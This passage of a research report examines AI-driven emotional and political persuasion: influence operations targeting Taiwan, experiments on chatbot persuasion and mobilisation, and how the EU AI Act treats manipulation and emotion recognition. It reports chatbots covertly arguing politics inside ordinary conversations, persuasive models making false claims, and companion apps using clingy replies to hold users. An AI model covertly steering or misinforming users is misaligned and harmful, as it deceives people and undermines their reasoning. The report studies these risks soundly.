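CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026) reports findings by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group. The accounts mostly criticised the ruling party, and posts from 100 of them drew more than 25 million views. That is considerable reach for a population of about 23 million, but one person can account for many views, and people can view a post without changing their minds.

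*China’s Disinformation Operations in Taiwan Are Changing with AI* (Jao, 2026) describes part of an AI prompt that someone accidentally left in a post on a Chinese content farm, a site that mass-produces articles. The prompt asked for a historically accurate version in Traditional Chinese for Taiwanese readers, no longer than 500 words. It did not mention emotion. One prompt cannot represent a whole industry, but it illustrates how language models can help propagandists simply by writing fluently and cheaply.

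None of these reports establishes that GoLaxy ran the 2026 accounts or that their operators inferred anyone's emotions.

### Evidence of a transfer from care

The public evidence that care technology has moved into working military or state influence systems is weak. EBSC shows that people who worked on treating stress also used concepts from that work in a plan for influencing populations, but there is no sign that a government has adopted the plan. GoLaxy is much closer to real operations, but its documents suggest that it drew on Cambridge Analytica, military research and China's domestic industry for monitoring public opinion rather than on care technology. Ohlberg traces that industry to the Communist Party's fear of online criticism and notes that GoLaxy was selling opinion-monitoring software by 2009.

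A firmer conclusion is difficult because military and intelligence agencies seldom publish what they buy. One of them could have adapted a therapy system without any public record. But they would not need therapy research to do what GoLaxy describes, since commercial software can already sort posts into positive and negative, and a general-purpose language model can write a sympathetic reply.

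## What experiments show about emotion in AI political persuasion

Researchers have used their own chatbots to run the controlled comparison that is missing for GoLaxy. Some people talk to a chatbot that argues for a political position, others talk to one about a harmless subject, and the researchers compare the two groups. The chatbots have changed many opinions. Those that concentrated on facts were usually more persuasive than those that told stories or appealed to people's values, but they had no advantage when researchers measured what people did instead of what they thought.

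### Facts and stories

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 42,357 people in the UK, using positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

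The researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight instructions for each conversation. The most basic instruction was simply to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points. The second-best instruction beat the basic one by 1.4 points, so the storytelling instruction beat it by 1.4 points at most.

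Two techniques that depend on understanding the listener did worse than the plain instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's values. The other was deep canvassing, in which a canvasser asks about voters' experiences, listens without judging and shares stories in return. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that these techniques may work less well for an AI than for a person, perhaps because people see it as less empathic. A chatbot also has no life stories of its own to share in deep canvassing.

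Personalisation made the model only slightly more persuasive. In some conversations the researchers gave the model the participant's first rating and written reasons for it, and they also trained some versions on details such as age, gender and party. Personalisation added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5, and never more than one point in any single test. Instructing the model to use facts added about five times as much. The personal details did not include a reading of the participant's mood, though people may well reveal how they feel when they explain an opinion.

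Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The Facebook experiments with personality-matched ads found larger relative gains, but they measured purchases and app installs, not political opinions.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the instruction to use facts worked because it led the models to make more checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested.

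The advantage of facts may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four models arguing about immigration and the minimum wage. The instruction made little difference overall. Three models became slightly more persuasive, but the share of people GPT-4.1 won over fell from 17 to 13 percentage points. On immigration, the chatbots were also more persuasive than a real campaign video, by 20 points to 14. But the video lasted a minute at most, while a typical conversation had seven exchanges, so the chatbots had more time to make their case.

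Persuasion by facts may be more respectable than persuasion by feeling, but only if the facts are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to concentrate on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. They found no sign that the false claims made it persuasive, since a model told to make things up was no more convincing than one given the ordinary instruction. But someone who changes their mind because of a false statistic, even in an unemotional conversation, has not had a reason they could properly inspect.

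### Candidates in three countries

Presidential candidates are a harder test of AI persuasion than an issue such as planning law, where people may be open to argument because they have never thought much about it. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran experiments before the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and published them in *Nature* in December 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

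AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that a conversation of about six minutes moved Donald Trump's supporters in the United States 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. The Star's *Studies* (2025) puts the shift among opposition supporters in Canada and Poland at up to 10 points. Such shifts don't necessarily change votes, since someone whose support for Harris rises from 10 to 14 out of 100 will almost certainly still vote for Trump.

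*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, describes an analysis of 27 strategies that the models used. Supplying facts was one of the best predictors of success. The models used emotional appeals less often, and these were less persuasive. This is weaker evidence than the comparison in *Science*, because the models chose their own strategies during the conversation. If a model used emotional appeals mainly when facts weren't persuading someone, those appeals would look ineffective even if they helped.

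The chatbots may also have used emotion in a less obvious way. AEI, a conservative-leaning think tank in Washington, contrasts the fear, anger and hope in ordinary campaign messages with the chatbots' calm conversations, which acknowledged people's concerns and appealed to widely shared values. Acknowledging a concern is an empathic response, and neither study tested how well the chatbots' facts persuaded people without it.

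The chatbots in the *Nature* study were better at winning over opponents than at increasing support among people who already favoured the candidate. About a third of the effect remained a month later.

### Signing a petition

Campaigns usually want people to vote, donate or sign something, and a change of opinion may not lead to any of these. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore measured whether people signed real petitions. Their two experiments involved 14,779 UK adults, some of whom took part in both. The petitions' causes included protecting trees, reducing child poverty, improving the lives of mother pigs and changing the voting system.

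Each participant talked for about seven minutes with a current model, either about a petition or, in the control group, about a neutral subject such as recycling. The researchers told the persuasive models not to reveal their purpose, and explained the experiment to participants afterwards. A signature counted only if the participant entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and submitted the form.

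In the first experiment, the persuasive conversation raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, which used newer models and different instructions, it raised the share by 19.7 points. The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people for each and 2,000 in the control group.

| Strategy | What the chatbot did | Increase in signing (percentage points) |
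|---|---|---|
| Combined | Chose freely among the seven strategies below | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Helped people plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Asked for a series of increasingly specific promises | 20.6 |
| Emotional activation | Used vivid images and injustice to arouse empathy and outrage | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Anticipated regret | Asked people to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
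| Identity labelling | Described people as the kind who act on their values | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Evidence of impact | Explained what one person's action achieves | Between 16.2 and 20.6 |
| Information about the issue | Gave facts, evidence and expert findings | 16.2 |

Hackenburg and colleagues show the result for emotional activation only as a point on a chart, but its place in their ranking limits it to the range in the table. The overall average is 19.7 points, so the four strategies without exact figures must average about 19. Emotional activation therefore probably did a little better than information and a little worse than the combined strategy. With groups of this size, chance could produce a gap of about four points between two strategies, so only larger gaps are good evidence that one strategy worked better than another.

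A failure to arouse emotion cannot easily explain this result. After the conversation, participants rated how strongly they had experienced each strategy's intended effect, and the strategies broadly produced those effects. People who got the emotional appeal seem to have felt it, but they signed at about the same rate as people who got a planning exercise.

Giving people information about the issue changed their opinions more than any other strategy, but it was the least effective at getting signatures. In both experiments, the conversations people said they learned most from changed their opinions most but did not produce more signatures.

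Hackenburg and colleagues favour the explanation that persuading people and mobilising them are different tasks. For example, someone asked to sign a petition about trees might doubt that it is needed, learn how much woodland has disappeared and move from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale. Their opinion has changed, but they are still neutral and have little reason to sign. Someone else might already score 6 but never have got round to acting. More facts will hardly change that person's opinion, but pointing out that they could sign now, in under a minute, may get them to do it. The data fit this account, since opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had.

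Emotion could matter in the second case, since anger about something people already oppose is a common reason to act. But emotional activation did not stand out from the other strategies, as it should have if anger were especially important. All eight strategies may have worked partly because, in each, the AI brought a sympathetic person to the point of signing and then asked them to sign.

Hackenburg and colleagues also report no correlation between a strategy's effect on opinions and its effect on signing, but they could easily have missed one. The second experiment compared only eight strategies, all with fairly similar effects on signing, so its correlation of 0.18 is compatible with anything from a strong negative relationship to a strong positive one. Information's weaker effect on signing is more useful evidence, but it was clearer in the second experiment than in the first, where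 information produced almost as many signatures as other instructions.

### Professional canvassers and the question of empathy

If feeling understood makes people easier to persuade, experienced canvassers should have an advantage over AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including members of the public, champion debaters and canvassers from a British fundraising firm. Participants messaged a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI.

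The 19 canvassers who argued about policy had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour in the experiment and could win up to £1,000 more. They moved opinions by 6.9 points, and the AI moved opinions by 5.9 points more. The AI was also 4.6 points more persuasive than the debaters, who chose the issues and prepared in advance.

In a separate experiment, the AI and 18 canvassers asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

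People also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. The experiment can't show whether empathy explains the donations, because the researchers did not vary empathy while keeping everything else the same. Donations may also have been affected by the concrete facts the AI was instructed to give about what a donation achieves, or by its ability to write faster and at greater length than any canvasser could.

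The ratings may themselves be a result of persuasion. Participants rated the AI higher on all 14 questions about what might have moved them to donate, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that feeling convinced in general may have raised every rating. Someone who has just decided to give money may remember the conversation as warm, clear and interesting. The largest differences were in help with planning, requests for commitment and information about impact, which have little to do with emotion.

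An experiment with the debaters suggests that the AI won because it could write more and faster. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it lost its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching. It also made fewer checkable claims, about 12 per conversation instead of about 37.

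Participants rated the slower AI's arguments, and how much they had learned from it, about 12 points lower, and their sense of being understood fell by about 7 points. This suggests that some of the empathy people perceive comes from how much the AI writes, since a partner who writes 300 words in reply to your worry seems to have taken it seriously. But because both kinds of rating fell, the experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of information from the effect of feeling understood.

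Some evidence suggests that listening does not play a large role in persuasion. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or attentive questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but these conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite a study in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

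In this contest, however, the canvassers had only a stranger's typed words to go on, whereas on a doorstep they can see a frown or hear impatience and change course. They also could not start typing until their partner had replied. The result is good evidence that AI is the better persuader by text, which is how many campaigns now contact voters, but it is not evidence that reading faces and voices is useless to those who can do it.

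Most of the effect faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When people from the charity experiment received another £1 after four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

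The AI's speed also makes it harder to call all of its success persuasion in the strict sense. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds, and few people could check them at that rate. Participants were very poor at noticing false claims, and the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people thought the partner had lied.

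### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

All of these experiments paid people to take part in a political conversation. Outside an experiment, a company or government that controlled a popular chatbot would have to persuade people who were using it for something else, such as planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested how well that would work.

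Researchers built a chatbot with the usual features, such as web search and voice, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After a month of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group, the chatbot began to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everybody. It did this only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about job losses, and at most once per conversation. The other two groups kept the ordinary chatbot. At the end of eight weeks, people in one of these two groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against their view.

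The covert arguments moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues estimated that in a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted support by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7) and the open conversation by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9).

The chatbot had few opportunities for covert persuasion, even though Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the subject because it comes up in conversations about work and money. After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned the subject to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic news story and topic suggestions to encourage such conversations, but by the end 40% of the group had still not encountered the subject.

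The scarcity of the chatbot's arguments explains only part of the weak result. Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.068 SD among people who received the arguments because of the experiment, still less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue heard more arguments but were no more persuaded. A passing remark in a conversation about something else may be too short to change a mind. The sentences that mentioned basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in open conversations.

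The timing of the measurements also favours the open conversation in this comparison. Researchers measured its effect within minutes, but people might have last read a covert argument days or weeks before being surveyed. Among people who had an opportunity for a covert conversation within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was larger, about 0.1 SD. That group may have differed from other users, but the result suggests that the true gap in strength is less than tenfold, though still large.

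The study found no clear evidence that trust or familiarity increased the chatbot's influence. The covert effect was 0.060 SD among people who trusted the chatbot before the experiment and 0.021 SD among those who did not, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Weekly surveys showed no clear increase in the effect over time. The chatbot was a general assistant with no instructions to build an emotional bond. Companion apps may differ, since their users have months or years to become attached and talk to them about more personal matters.

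Users who received covert arguments were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. People in the open conversation were far more likely to notice the attempt, but they changed their opinions anyway. Secrecy therefore helps a persuader mainly to reach people who would refuse an open conversation.

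### The cost of reaching people

How much that matters depends on how many people would refuse. Suppose a campaign can reach 100,000 users of a chatbot and 2% of them agree to an open conversation. If the conversation works as well on them as it did in the experiment, the campaign gains

100,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 420 supporters.

A covert effect of 1 point across all the users would produce

100,000 × 0.01 = 1,000 supporters.

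The covert campaign seems to gain more than twice as many supporters as the open one, although it affects each person much less. But its confidence interval runs from a loss of 1,600 supporters to a gain of 3,700, so it might have had no effect or even backfired. The more sensitive three-question scale gives slightly better evidence of a real effect, though its interval also just reaches zero. If the central estimates are right, an open campaign would overtake the covert one once about 4.8% of users agreed to talk.

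Both calculations are generous, because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot are likely to have firm opinions already, and Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. They also paid participants to hold at least ten conversations a week with the covert chatbot. But they told the chatbot to be restrained. A determined company could have its chatbot argue more often, or train a model specifically to persuade, though this would increase its risk of being caught.

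Open persuasion requires attention, which is expensive. Participants in the charity experiment earned about £12 an hour, so a ten-minute conversation cost about £2. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, so a charity that paid for attention at that rate would lose money, although real donors can give more than the £1 that the researchers handed out. The calculation is more favorable for petitions. Seven minutes of attention cost £1.40 and signing rose by 19.7 percentage points, so each additional signature would cost about £7 before computing costs.

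People sometimes raise politics with chatbots unprompted. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for a week in late September 2026, when elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of US conversations with its model Claude. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01%. These are small shares of a very large number of conversations, and they could grow as people rely more on chatbots for news.

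Emotion may be more useful for getting people's attention than for persuading them afterwards. A post that makes people angry or curious can draw them into a conversation, and the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues showed that a chatbot can delay users' departure. The political experiments could not detect this benefit because participants had agreed to talk, for pay, before the chatbot wrote anything.

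### Live emotion sensing

None of these experiments compared the same persuader with and without live emotion sensing, so emotional targeting in that sense remains untested. They did test emotional appeals, which worked about as well as most alternatives at producing signatures and less well than facts at changing opinions. They also tested personalisation based on opinions and demographic details, which helped slightly. The combined strategy in the petition study came closest to emotional targeting, because the chatbot could switch from outrage to planning depending on how the conversation was going. But that version also had more techniques to choose from than any other, so its small lead may not have come from reading people well.

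A proper test would compare three groups talking to the same chatbot. In the first, the chatbot would receive a running estimate of the participant's emotions from their face or voice. In the second, it would receive an estimate recorded from somebody else, as in the tutoring experiment that gave some learners extra help at random moments. In the third, it would receive no estimate. If the first group changed their minds more than the second, reading their emotions must have helped. If both changed their minds more than the third, the chatbot may merely have become more emotional.

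Such a trial would measure only what the sensors added, because a language model can already infer a good deal from typed words and it is hard to stop it from doing so. If live sensing helped as little as personalisation did in the *Science* study, the trial would need tens of thousands of conversations to detect the effect.

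## What European Union law forbids and permits

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI mainly by how people use it. Software that infers boredom from a face is illegal in a classroom but legal, with conditions, in a cinema. This approach suits emotion-reading AI because the same sensors and calculations can be used to help a patient recover or to sell a product. However, most of the Act's rules on emotion depend on where people use a system, what data it analyses and how much harm it does, rather than on its objective.

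The fullest guide to the Act's bans is the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

### Bans on manipulation and exploitation

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the techniques distort people's behaviour, or aim to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

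Manipulation can be forbidden even if nobody intended it. The Commission notes that a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because those techniques get better ratings during training. That could cover companion apps whose clingy replies no designer wrote. But the Commission excuses manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

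Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators must show distorted behaviour and significant harm, but they need not show that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired, because the Act treats people in these groups as less able to protect themselves. Two of the Commission's hypothetical examples involve care technology used to sell products. In one, a therapeutic chatbot pushes people with mental disabilities to buy expensive medical products. In the other, a system that uses emotion recognition to support disabled people in daily life steers them towards products with unrealistic promises.

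The Commission regards a company as persuading customers if it openly analyses their emotions to improve its service, but as manipulating them if it secretly infers their emotions and then offers products at higher prices when they are most likely to buy.

Manipulation alone is not illegal under the Act, however, because the harm must also be significant. Paying €5 too much for shoes would hardly qualify. The Commission says that regulators may consider how many people a system affects, but that the effect on each individual must also be significant. A company could therefore take a little money from millions of people without breaking this rule, though EU consumer law might still apply. The manipulative chatbots in the trial by Sabour and colleagues probably distorted people's decisions enough to meet the earlier conditions, but buying an over-budget fitness tracker would be a weak case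 of significant harm.

### Emotion inferred from the body

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, meaning data on physical or behavioural characteristics such as the face and voice. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 18 Emotion recognition system*, the definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue, so it doesn't cover software that only checks whether a driver is drowsy. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions or gestures, unless someone uses them to infer emotion.

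Software that infers emotion only from the meaning of written words, such as an app that detects sadness in the sentence "nobody called today", is not emotion recognition in the legal sense. HRD's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the Commission's guidelines do cover emotions inferred from keystrokes, so an app that detects sadness in slow, hesitant typing probably is emotion recognition.

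Article 5(1)(f), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the ban as limited to inferences from biometric data, based on the rest of the Act. Article 5(1)(f) doesn't state that limit, so a court could conceivably extend the ban to text. But the ban is narrower than the Act's definition of emotion recognition in that it mentions only emotions and not intentions, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out.

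Outside work and education, the Act generally classes emotion recognition as "high-risk" and permits it under conditions. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The high-risk list also includes AI systems intended to influence elections or voting behaviour, whether or not they read emotion. A campaign chatbot that argues with voters would be covered even if it only exchanged text.

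Organisations that use emotion recognition must tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for lawful crime detection. This is weaker than the safeguard Picard proposed, because people learn that a system is estimating their emotions but not necessarily what the estimate is. Chatbot providers must also make sure users know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

### Uses outside the Act

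The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor runs them. It does apply to police work. A health ministry using the population-wide system that Ćosić and colleagues proposed would have to follow the Act, but a defence ministry using the same software only for national security would not.

Research and testing before a product goes on sale are also exempt, except for tests in real-world conditions. The Commission says researchers may study how people respond to deceptive AI, which would allow laboratory experiments like the one on hidden objectives.

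Private individuals have no duties when they use a system for purely personal purposes. The Commission gives the example of an autistic person using emotion recognition. El Kaliouby and Picard developed a headset for this use before they founded Affectiva. The maker of such a headset would still have to meet all the high-risk requirements, but the wearer would not have to tell the person opposite that it was reading their face, because the duty to inform falls on professional users.

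### Dates and enforcement

The rules take effect in stages, and the EU has delayed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. This law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026.

| Date | Rules that begin to apply |
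|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation, exploitation, and inferring emotions at work and in education |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties to tell people about emotion recognition and about chatbots |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added by the omnibus |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for emotion recognition and for systems intended to influence votes |
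| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products already covered by EU safety law |

The omnibus postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition by 16 months but left the existing bans in place. Its new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material. A shop that reads emotions from customers' faces must tell them, but the software's maker does not have to meet the Act's accuracy standards until December 2027.

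The delay was partly because European standards bodies had twice missed deadlines for the technical standards that would help companies comply. European Parliament Research reports that the bodies published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

Companies that break the bans face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the bans, and anyone who suspects a violation can complain. But about a year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action to enforce them. The threat of a fine may have kept some products off the market, but no published decision yet shows how much harm counts as "significant".

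### Sensitive data and political advertising

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers every kind of personal data, including text, so it applies to much that falls outside the AI Act's definition of emotion recognition. It gives extra protection to data about health, political opinions, religion, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Organisations may process these data only under specific exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent or the provision of health care.

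European Union law's list of sensitive data does not include emotion. It includes biometric data only when someone uses them to identify a person, so a camera that estimates a passer-by's mood without trying to identify them is not necessarily processing sensitive data. However, the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the extra protection also covers information that reveals sensitive matters indirectly. An estimate that someone is depressed would be health data, while a note that they had a dull weekend probably would not. An estimate that someone is lonely falls somewhere in between. Organisations need a legal basis to process even ordinary personal data, and people have a right to know what organisations do with their data.

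The Digital Services Act further limits advertising on online platforms. Platforms may not use sensitive data to profile people for advertisements, or show advertisements based on profiling to users they know to be children. Wynn-Williams alleges that Facebook once targeted insecure teenagers. The second rule would forbid this in Europe today, and no one would have to prove what the teenagers felt.

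Regulation 2024/900, which has applied in full since October 2025, covers political advertising. Advertisements must carry a label showing who paid for them and whether they are targeted. An online campaign may use personal data to target people only if it collected the data directly from them and they explicitly consented to its use for political advertising. It may not profile them using sensitive data, or target anyone more than a year below voting age. In the three months before an election or referendum, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy political advertising services.

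These rules would have prohibited much of what Cambridge Analytica promised its clients, because the friends of people who took Kogan's quiz had not consented to anything. They apply to every kind of profile, so a regulator does not have to decide whether a score measures personality, mood or income. The labels probably protect people less, because a warning helped little in the experiments on personality-matched political advertisements.

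Google and Meta responded by withdrawing from political advertising in the EU, saying the rules were unworkable. Their withdrawal stops emotional targeting in paid political advertisements on their services, but it also takes a cheap way to advertise away from small campaigns that don't target anyone. It doesn't affect fake accounts that post without buying advertisements.

### A care robot and a tutor

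A care home breaks no rule by using a robot to remind residents to take their pills. If the robot infers distress from a resident's face or voice, it counts as a high-risk system, and the home must tell residents about it. If it is meant for medical treatment, the EU's law on medical devices may apply too. The ban on emotion recognition at work would prevent the home from using the robot to monitor its nurses' moods, but it would not protect residents, because they are not employees.

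A care robot could break the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities if it pressed people too hard. The Commission describes a robot that exploits older people's situation and forces them into activities against their will, seriously harming their mental health, but adds that assistive robots in general are not affected by the ban. Pepper's false claim to share people's taste in exercise would be a deceptive technique, but getting someone to do ten more wrist turns is not significant harm.

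Most disputes about medication would be harder to judge. A regulator would need to show that the robot, rather than a nurse or a relative, overcame the resident's refusal and that the resident suffered as a result. If the pill improved the resident's health, the ban would hardly apply, even if the resident had good reasons for refusing. ElliQ's code of ethics protects that choice better than the Act does, because under the code users agree to their own wellness goals.

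Schools in the European Union may not use tutoring software that infers boredom or frustration from pupils' faces, even if it helps them learn. Affective AutoTutor, which read facial features and posture, would therefore be illegal in a classroom there outside genuine research. MathSpring has the same objective but infers similar emotions mainly from how pupils answer questions. Those answers probably aren't biometric data, so the ban probably doesn't apply to it.

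A school might not know what its software infers. A supplier could say that its tutoring software measures "attention", or that it detects fatigue, which the definition excludes. Yawning and looking away can indicate either fatigue or boredom. An inspector would have to examine the software's outputs and how it acts on them. If it responds to "fatigue" with encouragement and a more interesting exercise, it is probably detecting boredom.

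### An advertisement test and a companion app

Affectiva's webcam tests with volunteers are legal. They normally count as emotion recognition, so the company must already inform participants and must meet the high-risk rules from December 2027. It also needs a legal basis under the GDPR, and the volunteers' consent is the obvious choice.

A supplier might avoid the high-risk rules by saying that its system counts smiles and predicts sales without inferring emotion. Some of the models described earlier work this way, and the Act excludes the mere detection of a smile. But the definition lists amusement and satisfaction as examples of emotions, so a system that reports that "viewers enjoyed the joke" would meet it. A tool that predicts an audience's reaction without recording anyone uses no biometric data from viewers when it makes the prediction, although its developers may have trained it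 on recordings of earlier viewers.

A companion app that infers loneliness from typed messages is not an emotion recognition system under the AI Act. The Act requires the app to make clear that it is a machine, but not to tell users that it is estimating how lonely they are. If the user switches to voice and the app analyses their tone, it becomes high-risk, even though its purpose and the information it has about the user may hardly change.

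Loneliness is not one of the vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b) either. The Commission explains that anyone can be lonely, so loneliness is not a specific social or economic situation. It adds that exploiting loneliness may still break the general ban on manipulation, and gives the example of a companion app that uses emotional cues to make users dependent, with possible consequences such as suicidal behaviour. Children have more protection. The Commission says that simulated emotional responses can exploit children's vulnerability by encouraging unhealthy attachment.

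Proving significant harm to an adult would be difficult. In the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective reply to a goodbye kept people in the app for an extra 82 seconds. Someone who received such a reply five times a day, and reacted the same way each time, would lose about 42 hours a year. The Commission allows regulators to consider accumulated harm, but users might say they enjoyed those hours. A regulator building a case would want to see from the company's own experiments how each reply changed usage and whether the company knew that lonely users were staying longest.

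### A foreign influence operation

Suppose a company like GoLaxy, working for a foreign intelligence service, sorts Europeans' posts into positive and negative and uses fake accounts to send those people political messages. The AI Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output. But sorting posts by sentiment is not emotion recognition under the Act, because it relies on text.

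The national security exemption might also protect the operation. Its wording does not limit it to European governments. However, one of the Act's recitals bases the exemption on member states' responsibility for their own security, so a court might refuse to extend it to a hostile state. A contractor that also sold the same system to ordinary businesses could not claim the exemption for those sales.

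If the Act did apply, the operators' software would probably be high-risk because of its political purpose, but the operators would be unlikely to register it or submit to an audit. The ban on manipulation would require proof that deception distorted people's behaviour and caused significant harm. The Commission mentions physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, sometimes compounded by harm to society. It is unclear whether changing someone's vote with a lie would count as significant harm.

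Other rules apply more clearly in theory. Profiling Europeans by their political opinions without a valid exception would violate the GDPR, and buying advertising services just before an election would violate Regulation 2024/900. But that regulation does not cover political opinions that people express in a personal capacity, and an AI persona is designed to look like a private person expressing an opinion. Investigators would first have to show who was behind the account, and even then a fine would have little effect on a company with no assets in Europe.

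### Too narrow or too broad

Prégent (2026), in *Emotional privacy*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy at Leiden University, argues that the Act protects people only partially and perhaps temporarily. Providers can avoid the high-risk rules by documenting that their system poses no significant risk, unless it profiles individuals, as most emotion recognition does. The Commission notes that a system that avoids the high-risk category is still subject to the bans.

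Prégent also objects that the medical and safety exceptions could let some of the most intrusive systems into workplaces. The Commission interprets both exceptions strictly and does not accept general monitoring of employees' stress as a safety measure. Data protection and employment law still apply to whatever the exceptions allow. Even so, an employer who wants to monitor staff has a reason to call the monitoring a safety measure.

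Prégent also cites the researcher Andrew McStay, who warns that a call centre could discipline an employee for sounding grumpy as long as the software did not infer that the employee was grumpy. This loophole may be smaller than McStay suggests, because "grumpy" describes an emotion and a manager who acts on that label is treating it as an inference. But measuring loudness is not emotion recognition, so the law would still let the manager punish employees for being loud, with much the same effect on them.

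The Act justifies its caution about emotion recognition largely by the technology's unreliability. Prégent's strongest point is that the case for restriction may therefore weaken as the technology improves, even though an accurate system could invade privacy more. That is a good reason not to base the rules on accuracy alone. But the Act also justifies the ban at work and in education by the imbalance of power there, which better software would not change. Its bans on manipulation and exploitation also apply equally to accurate systems.

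The omission of text seems more serious than any of these gaps. The Act is stricter about faces than about text, although language models can infer a good deal about people's feelings from what they write and the evidence for reading emotion from faces is weaker. One argument for this difference is that people choose their words more deliberately than their expressions, and another is that a rule covering all text would make ordinary customer-service software high-risk. The EU could instead extend the duty to inform to any system that infers an individual's emotions from private conversations and uses them to influence that person. This would cover the companion app but not a company counting complaints.

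Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the Act from the opposite side, for overregulation and excessive demands on high-risk systems. Raposo calls the omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give the EU more time. The autism headset supports part of this criticism, because a small company making an aid for autistic people would face much the same requirements as a company selling facial analysis to shops. The ban in schools likewise prohibits a tutor that helps pupils as well as one that monitors them.

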